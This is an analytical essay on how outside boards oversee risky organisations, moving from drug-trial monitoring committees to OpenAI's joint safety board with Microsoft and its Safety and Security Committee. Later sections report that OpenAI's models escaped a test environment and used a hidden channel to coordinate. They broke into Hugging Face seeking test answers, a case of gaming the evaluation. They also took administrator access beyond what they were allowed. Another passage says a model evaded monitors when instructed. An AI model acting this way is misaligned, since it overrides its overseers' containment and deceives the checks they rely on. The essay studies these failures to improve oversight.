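Drug companies use a different kind of outside board, called a data monitoring committee or data safety monitoring board, to review results during large clinical trials. Neither patients nor doctors usually know who is receiving the new drug, and the company paying for the trial (the sponsor) does not see the results as they come in. The committee's members are independent experts who do see them and can advise the sponsor to stop the trial if the drug seems to be harming people.

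The committee and the sponsor usually agree before the trial how large a difference between the groups would justify stopping. This protects patients, because nobody can move the limit to explain away a bad result. It also protects the sponsor from false alarms. A committee that compared the groups at ten evenly spaced points, and stopped whenever the difference passed the usual 5 per cent significance test, would wrongly stop about 19 per cent of trials of a drug with no effect, so committees that look often need a stricter limit. NASA's managers, by contrast, set limits on damage to the shuttle's O-rings after they had seen the damage.

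In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol. Its trial, ILLUMINATE, assigned 7,533 patients at high risk of heart disease to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and another 7,534 to atorvastatin plus a placebo. Pfizer planned to follow the patients for an average of four and a half years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010).

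The monitoring committee reviewed the major events every month. In early November it told Pfizer there was no reason to stop the trial. At the end of the month a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval of torcetrapib (Patient Care). But at the next review, on 1 December, the committee counted 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the other group, as Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reported.

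If torcetrapib had made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. The expected number in each would have been 66.5, with a standard deviation of

√133 / 2 ≈ 5.8

The actual count differed from the expected number by 15.5 deaths, or about 2.7 standard deviations. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance slightly less than 1% of the time.

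The committee recommended stopping the trial. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the data before Saturday 2 December, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). At 4 p.m. that day, Pfizer told the US Food and Drug Administration that it was suspending the trial, and by night it had announced that it was ending the whole programme. Patients had been in the trial for a median of 550 days, about a third of the planned time.

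Pfizer had hired the committee itself, as sponsors customarily do (Global Action on Aging), so the committee's influence did not come from outside funding. The committee saw the death figures before Pfizer did, so Pfizer could not prepare a favourable interpretation in advance. Once Pfizer knew the figures, ignoring them would have meant giving patients a drug that appeared to be killing some of them, and later explaining that to regulators and probably to courts. Although the committee's role was formally advisory, Pfizer had almost no defensible way to reject its advice.

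One trial cannot show how often sponsors follow such advice. Torcetrapib was also a relatively easy case, because deaths are simple to count and the difference was large. A sponsor facing an uncertain rise in a milder side effect could more easily dispute the advice.

### Why some boards changed decisions

Four features help to explain the different results.

| Board | Rule fixed in advance | Access to raw data | Publication | Can the organisation get rid of it? |
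|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | None | None announced | A summary, never produced | Yes, and it did |
| Axon's ethics board | A promise to consult it | Whatever Axon chose to share | Reports, later removed from Axon's website | Yes |
| NASA's safety panel | None | Observes operations, but relies on NASA's analysis | Annual report | No, but it has removed members |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes for posts, not for policy changes | Individual cases and some company data | Decisions and recommendations | It cannot fire members but can stop funding |
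| Trial monitoring committee | Usually a stopping limit | Sees results before the sponsor | Usually through the trial's results | Difficult during a trial |

A rule fixed in advance and access to raw data probably matter most, because together they make it hardest for the organisation to reinterpret a warning. Publication is a weaker safeguard; NASA's panel published its concerns for decades and still had little influence before *Columbia*. But without publication, outsiders could not have compared Meta's 74 per cent with the 19 per cent it had demonstrably carried out in full.

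A legal basis keeps a board in existence even when the organisation would prefer to have none, but it does not make the organisation follow the board's advice. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, argued that ethics boards need law as a "backstop" because a company can set ethical advice aside when money is at stake. He had in mind a law forbidding certain products outright, which is a stronger check than requiring a company to keep a board.

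Axon's early record is the main counterexample. Its board had no legal protection and no veto, yet it kept facial recognition off the cameras for about six years. Advice alone can change a decision when the chief executive is willing to listen. But the board could not hold Smith to that decision once he changed his mind.

### What outsiders don't know, and how long they take

The main objection to outside boards is that their members know too little and take too long, and these cases offer plenty of support for it. NASA's panel missed the danger in the 1996 contract. Meta's board ruled on the British riot posts about eight months after the riots, too late for their removal to calm the unrest. Axon's board spent more than a year on the drone, and Smith then announced a different plan within days of a shooting. A company that had to wait for advice like this before every product release would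 lose customers to its rivals.

The torcetrapib committee shows that outsiders can be fast and well informed. It knew more than Pfizer about the question that mattered because the trial's designers let the committee, but not the sponsor, see the data. It was fast because it met every month and had a narrow question to answer. Meta's board also has an expedited procedure, which it used after Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, but it issued only two expedited decisions that year.

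This reply is less convincing for broader questions. A committee can count deaths every month, but NASA's panel could not have learned from a monthly figure how much expertise the agency was losing to its contractor. To address this, NASA lent the panel its own engineers, which gave the members better technical help but made them more dependent on the organisation they were judging.

An AI company could copy part of the trial system by giving outside experts the results of an agreed safety test before its own managers see them. The company and the experts would have to agree in advance which result should stop a release. That is much harder than setting a limit on deaths, because a model's test score may be a poor predictor of the harm the model will do once millions of people use it.

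## The OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose approval either company was supposed to need before deploying its most capable models. The best evidence on how this worked comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, former OpenAI executives and directors testified about disputed releases. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's shift to profit, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the safety reviews.

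### What needed approval

The two companies described the board in October 2023, in papers for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft (2023) dated the board's processes to 2021. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", so by its account these deployments needed the board's consent. Microsoft described a weaker requirement, in which the thresholds triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". A company can hold a review and still release the model, whatever the review finds.

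The board dealt only with deployment and had no say over whether to train a larger model. Neither paper gave the threshold. Staff at the two companies prepared the evidence, which included the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and sometimes outside evaluations. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, to which it could add filters and other safeguards.

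Neither paper named the board's members, said how many each company appointed, or explained what happened if they disagreed. In principle, each company could restrain the other, a check that a purely internal committee lacks. But Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and wanted its models for the Bing search engine, so the same launch date could put pressure on both companies, which is when a second reviewer helps least.

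According to OpenAI, the first release that qualified for review was GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. Helen Toner, who was an OpenAI director at the time, said in her deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and she compared making AI models to alchemy (Lopatto, 2026).

### The Bing test in India

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The chatbot soon became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months earlier, and Semafor reported that Microsoft had not at first disclosed testing it there.

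Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, made a more serious claim in the New York Times in June 2024. He said he had been told that Microsoft began the Indian test in 2022 without the safety board's approval. By his account, the board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a "predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its account and acknowledged that some of the tests had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

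Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but sworn testimony now supports the main part of it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, told the court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), a TechCrunch report. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she was concerned that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

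Shaw's remark about a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in its paper that the joint board's processes had existed since 2021 and had covered GPT-4. Perhaps the arrangement was informal at first and was named later. If so, Microsoft's staff may not have known that a small test needed approval. The breach would then be more innocent, but the consent right would also have been weaker in practice than it later appeared in writing.

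OpenAI's directors apparently heard about the breach by accident. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after an hours-long board meeting at which nobody had raised it. The article became an exhibit in the lawsuit.

### Three enhancements, one approval

Hagey also described a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

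This is a journalist's reconstruction, so it is weaker evidence than Campbell's testimony. It also does not establish what Altman knew when he spoke, and he could have been careless or badly briefed. Either way, the directors were relying on the chief executive to tell them whether a check on his own company had taken place. Toner found the discrepancy because she asked for the paperwork. She would not have needed to ask if the joint board had sent its decisions directly to the directors.

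### Did GPT-4 Turbo need approval?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the first-hand account of the dispute over its safety review. In a deposition reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she had the board review the model anyway.

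Peters did not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave a similar account in her deposition and named it. So did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in a 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors in 2023.

OpenAI's lawyers attacked the memo as hearsay, with some success. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever agreed that the screenshots in that section had all come from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

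Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra. That went further than the evidence, because Murati had sworn that she put the model through one. Her version is more reliable because she handled the matter herself and had no obvious reason to help OpenAI, a rival of the company she now runs. But her testimony doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, since a lawyer might have given Altman a tentative opinion and Murati a more careful one.

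There was also a reasonable case for an exemption, since a cheaper variant of GPT-4 might not have added much risk if the board had already approved the original. Standards often drift through decisions like this one. The companies could have prevented the argument by agreeing beforehand on who would decide whether a release fell under the rule. The board reviewed the model only because an executive doubted what her boss had told her and checked.

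### The directors fire Altman

OpenAI's directors had more power than any safety board. They governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and they could dismiss the chief executive. No investor had a seat on their board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo) dismissed the chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman.

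The Indian test was one of the red flags that led to the decision to remove Altman, according to TechCrunch, but the directors had also lost trust in him for other reasons. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and testified that he had waited for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent his memo by disappearing e-mail and kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

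After Toner published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. Directors are not fully independent of a chief executive who helps decide whether they stay.

By 22 November, Altman was set to return as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were leaving the board. Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

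Money was one reason employees opposed Altman's firing. They expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that deal in doubt. Sutskever said he was not worried about his own stake. He had also badly misjudged the staff, expecting them not to "feel strongly either way" about Altman.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and made clear that their colleagues could follow. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join them, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Many of them might have hesitated to give up their salaries and shares without Microsoft's offer. Because of the offer, the directors faced losing nearly all of OpenAI's staff to an investor that already had access to the company's technology.

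The directors also never explained themselves. Their public statement gave no examples to support its claim that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). They may have wanted to protect the people who had confided in them. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, became interim chief executive. She later criticised the decision and testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Staff who knew nothing about the missing approvals had little reason to take the directors' side.

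OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think this was one of them. The directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival developer, but it did not happen.

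Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience, and better preparation would probably have helped. The directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo and published a few documented examples. They could have tried a smaller step first, such as ordering the joint safety board to report to them directly. But employees would still have had their shares and Microsoft's offer, so I doubt better preparation would have been enough.

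They did get something in return for leaving. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and OpenAI agreed to an investigation.

### The law firm's review

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not a full report. WilmerHale found that the firing had followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had moved too quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI published the summary.

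The firm also concluded that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This seems to conflict with the evidence about India and the missing approvals, though whether it does may depend on what counts as a safety concern. The directors believed they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, but they apparently did not believe that GPT-4 was about to cause a disaster. A board that meets every few weeks can do little about safety if it can't trust the chief executive's reports.

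Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", and said they had told the investigators this. They did not dispute the finding that they had acted within their powers. In an article for the Economist that May, they argued that companies like OpenAI could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and called for regulation.

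### What became of the joint board

OpenAI warned in October 2023 that the joint board's role "may evolve". Two months later it published a safety framework with a different procedure. An internal group would review safety reports, executives would decide on releases, and the directors could reverse those decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). This gives the directors less control than they would have if releases required their consent.

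When OpenAI (2025) described its oversight to governments before a summit in Paris, it named that internal group and a committee of directors formed in 2024 as the bodies responsible. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have announced that the joint board had closed, and if they did abolish it, they did not have to explain why. The board may still exist in some form, but the public record does not show whether any model since GPT-4 Turbo has needed its approval.

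### Getting around a veto

There is no public record of the joint board refusing a release, and Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. The known disputes were about whether a release had needed approval or had received it. Microsoft could regard the Indian trial as a small test, and Altman could regard GPT-4 Turbo as a version of something already approved. Boeing employees similarly planned to describe the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as an addition to an existing system. A veto is easy to avoid if the people who want the release also decide whether the veto applies. The simplest remedy is to let the safety board make that decision, and to treat every test on the public as a release unless the board decides otherwise.

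The directors' failure is harder to remedy. Nobody disputed their legal right to fire Altman, but OpenAI could not operate without its staff or Microsoft's computers, and both the staff and Microsoft wanted him back. The director of Naval Reactors does not face this problem, because Navy engineers who dislike a decision cannot take the reactor programme to a competitor. Firing the chief executive was also about the most disruptive thing OpenAI's directors could do. Holding back one model until they had seen the joint board's signed approval would have threatened far fewer people's shares, and staff would have understood the reason much more easily.

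## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors with the power to hold back the company's models. OpenAI created it in May 2024, six months after Sam Altman returned as chief executive and most of the directors who had fired him left. Since October 2025, the committee's powers have rested on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a much firmer basis than the joint board with Microsoft had. The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test. There is no public evidence that any of the earlier warnings had reached the committee.

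### A committee with the chief executive on it

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a committee led by four directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five of the company's technical leaders also joined, including the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, which also included Altman. Its first job was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

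The committee was a very weak oversight body, but it made some sense as a working group, because the people who ran the safety teams probably knew best what needed fixing.

The review led OpenAI to rebuild the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman and the technical leaders left the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of each major model.

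The committee could now delay model releases, and none of its members were OpenAI employees, but it still learned about the models mainly from the people whose decisions it was checking.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to raise money more like an ordinary company. In October 2025 they let it turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

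In return, OpenAI made 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who regard the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", has checked them one by one. The most important for safety are:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the company develops and deploys models.
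- A contract gives the committee a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee may require the company to reduce a risk, and may halt a release.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may observe all the company's board meetings.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Unlike Boeing's directors, OpenAI's must disregard shareholders' interests, which protects a director who wants to delay a lucrative model. The rule does less to restrain a director who wants to release a model early, because anyone who expects AI to cure diseases can argue in good faith that an early release serves humanity.

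*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports an interview in which Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". That is more modest than the consent right that "right of approval" suggests. OpenAI has not published the contract, which would show which description is right. The company also hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders don't know how far the right extends.

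### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI staff, sits below the committee. Its duties come from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI introduced in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical research, cyberattacks and AI research, and sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs strong safeguards during development as well as before release.

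According to *Not For Private Gain*, the framework makes the group responsible for judging how a model might cause severe harm, whether it has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The leaders make the decision, and the committee oversees it.

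The advisory group's members work for the executives they advise, so the committee is freer to disagree with those executives, but it has much less direct access to the evidence. Before a problem reaches the committee's directors, it passes through the testers, the advisory group and the executives, any of whom may decide that it isn't serious. NASA's reviews before the *Challenger* disaster lost detail in much the same way.

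It is also unclear how stable the lower levels are. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Two formal delays

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. But at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

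The committee has a better record than the joint board with Microsoft, which is not known to have refused anything. According to Kolter, OpenAI informally delayed models until it had answered the committee's questions, so in practice the committee had something close to a consent right, even if the contract calls it something else.

Neither Kolter nor OpenAI has disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or why. His testimony could describe a two-day wait for a missing report or a two-month wait for a dangerous flaw to be fixed. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they could easily give.

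### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The company had relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the test and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. They escaped it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for answers to the test.

Drawing on OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. Around 700 took part in the attack, stealing Hugging Face's internal credentials and copying several of its private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

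OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the company's staff knew. Together with the dates that Not For Private Gain took from the technical report, it shows four occasions when somebody noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
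| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service | The security team closed the gaps it knew about, and evaluations restarted on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

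OpenAI took at least seven weeks after the first sighting to understand what was happening. The agents had been inside Hugging Face's servers since 11 July, nine days before OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible.

The July outage was the best chance to stop this. When the security team rebuilt the crashed service, it deleted the message board without realising what it was, and the agents soon set up another. Somebody at OpenAI had known about the board since May, but nobody told the security team why it mattered, so the team treated a failure of containment as an ordinary security fault.

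OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

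Some of this looks like normalization of deviance. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and the advice of 27 June suggests that responders had come to tolerate odd behaviour in these tests. But hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were. A test of hacking ability produces a lot of suspicious activity when it works properly, and responders can't stop every run that triggers an alert. Still, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

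### Did the warnings reach the committee?

OpenAI's long account of the incident never mentions the committee, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the members about the earlier failures. They probably didn't know, since the May sighting had not reached even the leaders responsible for the July response, and the committee's part-time directors sit several levels above those leaders.

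Even well-informed members might have had no obvious occasion to act. Their known interventions all concerned releases, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agreements with the attorneys general also cover model development, so the committee could have asked how OpenAI contained its experiments, but its approval wasn't needed to start them. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India bypassed a required review, whereas OpenAI's experiment may not have required one.

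The committee had a clearer role after the incident. On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls and their impact. It later promised to take its findings to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the review. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. The inquiry was serious, but OpenAI has not published any conclusions from the committee about the committee's own part, including why it had not heard sooner.

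### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules. Monitoring is now compulsory whenever OpenAI trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that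 the alarm is false.

In June the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under this rule, a run should stop unless someone has shown that it is safe. The Aerospace Corporation has reviewed rockets on the same principle for decades.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, which suggests that the company took the incident seriously. After a year without incidents, a company may be tempted to cut back by exempting one low-risk experiment and then another. A rule that only the committee could grant exemptions would guard against this, but OpenAI has not announced one.

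OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November, according to its *Safety* page. Later that month, OpenAI said that research jobs would stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, and that it could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

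Speed of that kind would have helped once OpenAI understood the problem, but that took seven weeks. Its promise of clearer rules is more relevant. The rules would cover when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but OpenAI's announcement of them does not mention the committee. The simplest improvement would be to send every serious containment failure straight to the committee, without leaving managers to decide whether it is important enough.

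### Clearing Astra

While OpenAI was dealing with the break-in, it was preparing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so in any category. It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the August decision.

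During those weeks OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards, and it published some encouraging results. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra did not try in any.

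OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was releasing the model just after making those monitors a compulsory part of its defences. The company responded that most of these results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

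That answer is reasonable, but a model that hides its reasoning better may also look better behaved than it is. A committee outside management is supposed to judge this sort of trade-off. Kolter's testimony about a "final review" suggests that the committee examined Astra before release, but neither announcement mentions it. OpenAI's executives concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. What the company published does not show whether the committee agreed at once, asked for more or caused some of the delay.

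If the committee did review Astra, it had no agreed standard to apply. OpenAI had intended to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical, and the existing version contained no safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain argues that the company therefore improvised its safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI had no equivalent of the stopping limit that is set before a drug trial begins. The company itself designed the safeguards, set the standard for them and judged that they met it.

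The new safeguards were stricter than the old ones, so this wasn't drift in the ordinary sense. The risk lies with the next Critical model, whose developers will probably treat what OpenAI accepted for Astra as the starting point, even though nobody had decided beforehand that it was enough.

### The critics' case

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report was written by staff at two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, who want tougher oversight of OpenAI. The report is still fairly careful. It credits the committee with having delayed releases and classes most of the 20 commitments as met or presumably met. Its main criticism is that the committee may lack the means to use its powers.

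All the committee's members are part-time, and Kolter also runs a university department. The nonprofit has hired people to manage its grants, but Nathan Calvin and his co-authors found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the committee. Calvin had told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed to think this unnecessary. When a lawyer at the trial asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He has a point, because the committee doesn't need its own laboratory, and OpenAI had promised it regular contact with the company's safety teams. But members who rely entirely on those teams are in much the same position as NASA's old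 safety offices. Three or four analysts who answered only to Kolter could read incident reports and notice when two teams were describing the same problem, which might have been enough in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI may have assigned people to the committee without announcing it. The company has published neither the agreement under which it supplies staff to the nonprofit nor the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

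The overlap between the two boards is another weakness. When the report came out, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but its own directors would largely be dismissing themselves. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear more about the business than outsiders would. The agreements require them to take annual training in their two sets of duties, which will help directors who are confused about those duties but not those who have a conflict of interest.

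The critics also object to a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI risks a penalty in California if it breaks this framework, which is weaker than the Preparedness Framework in several ways:

- It does not require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level.
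- OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its models, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits it to working with third parties.
- The Safety Advisory Group has no assigned responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.
- It applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, and much less to those it uses internally.

A company has an obvious reason to promise less when it can be fined for breaking the promise, so the narrow legal document doesn't prove that OpenAI means to abandon the broader one. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that OpenAI paused work on Astra as the model approached the Critical level. But the parts OpenAI left out of the legal document are the ones it could most easily drop under pressure. The gap for internal models matters most, because the Hugging Face break-in began with an internal test.

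OpenAI had gone 17 months without updating its Preparedness Framework, despite intending to review it at least once a year. The framework did not include the committee's power to stop a release. In August, OpenAI defended the framework as having "already guided us through other capability transitions". Less than two weeks later, it accepted that it needed a broader approach and promised to revise the framework.

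### A new member and an approaching stock listing

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee (Christiano, 2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

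Christiano's appointment may also have met a deadline. The agreements required OpenAI to have, by late October, a second director besides Kolter who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano mentioned joining only that board, so he appears to qualify. He also brings the committee expertise in how models come to misbehave, which would have been useful in May. But he can't do the work of a staff, and a part-time member still has to know which questions to ask.

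Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because most of what outsiders know about its decisions came from a lawsuit. OpenAI's first annual report on its progress towards the mission, due around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October, was an opportunity to correct this. Not For Private Gain called for the report to cover the committee's delays, figures for its resources, and what its members had known before the break-in. But the agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without covering any of those topics.

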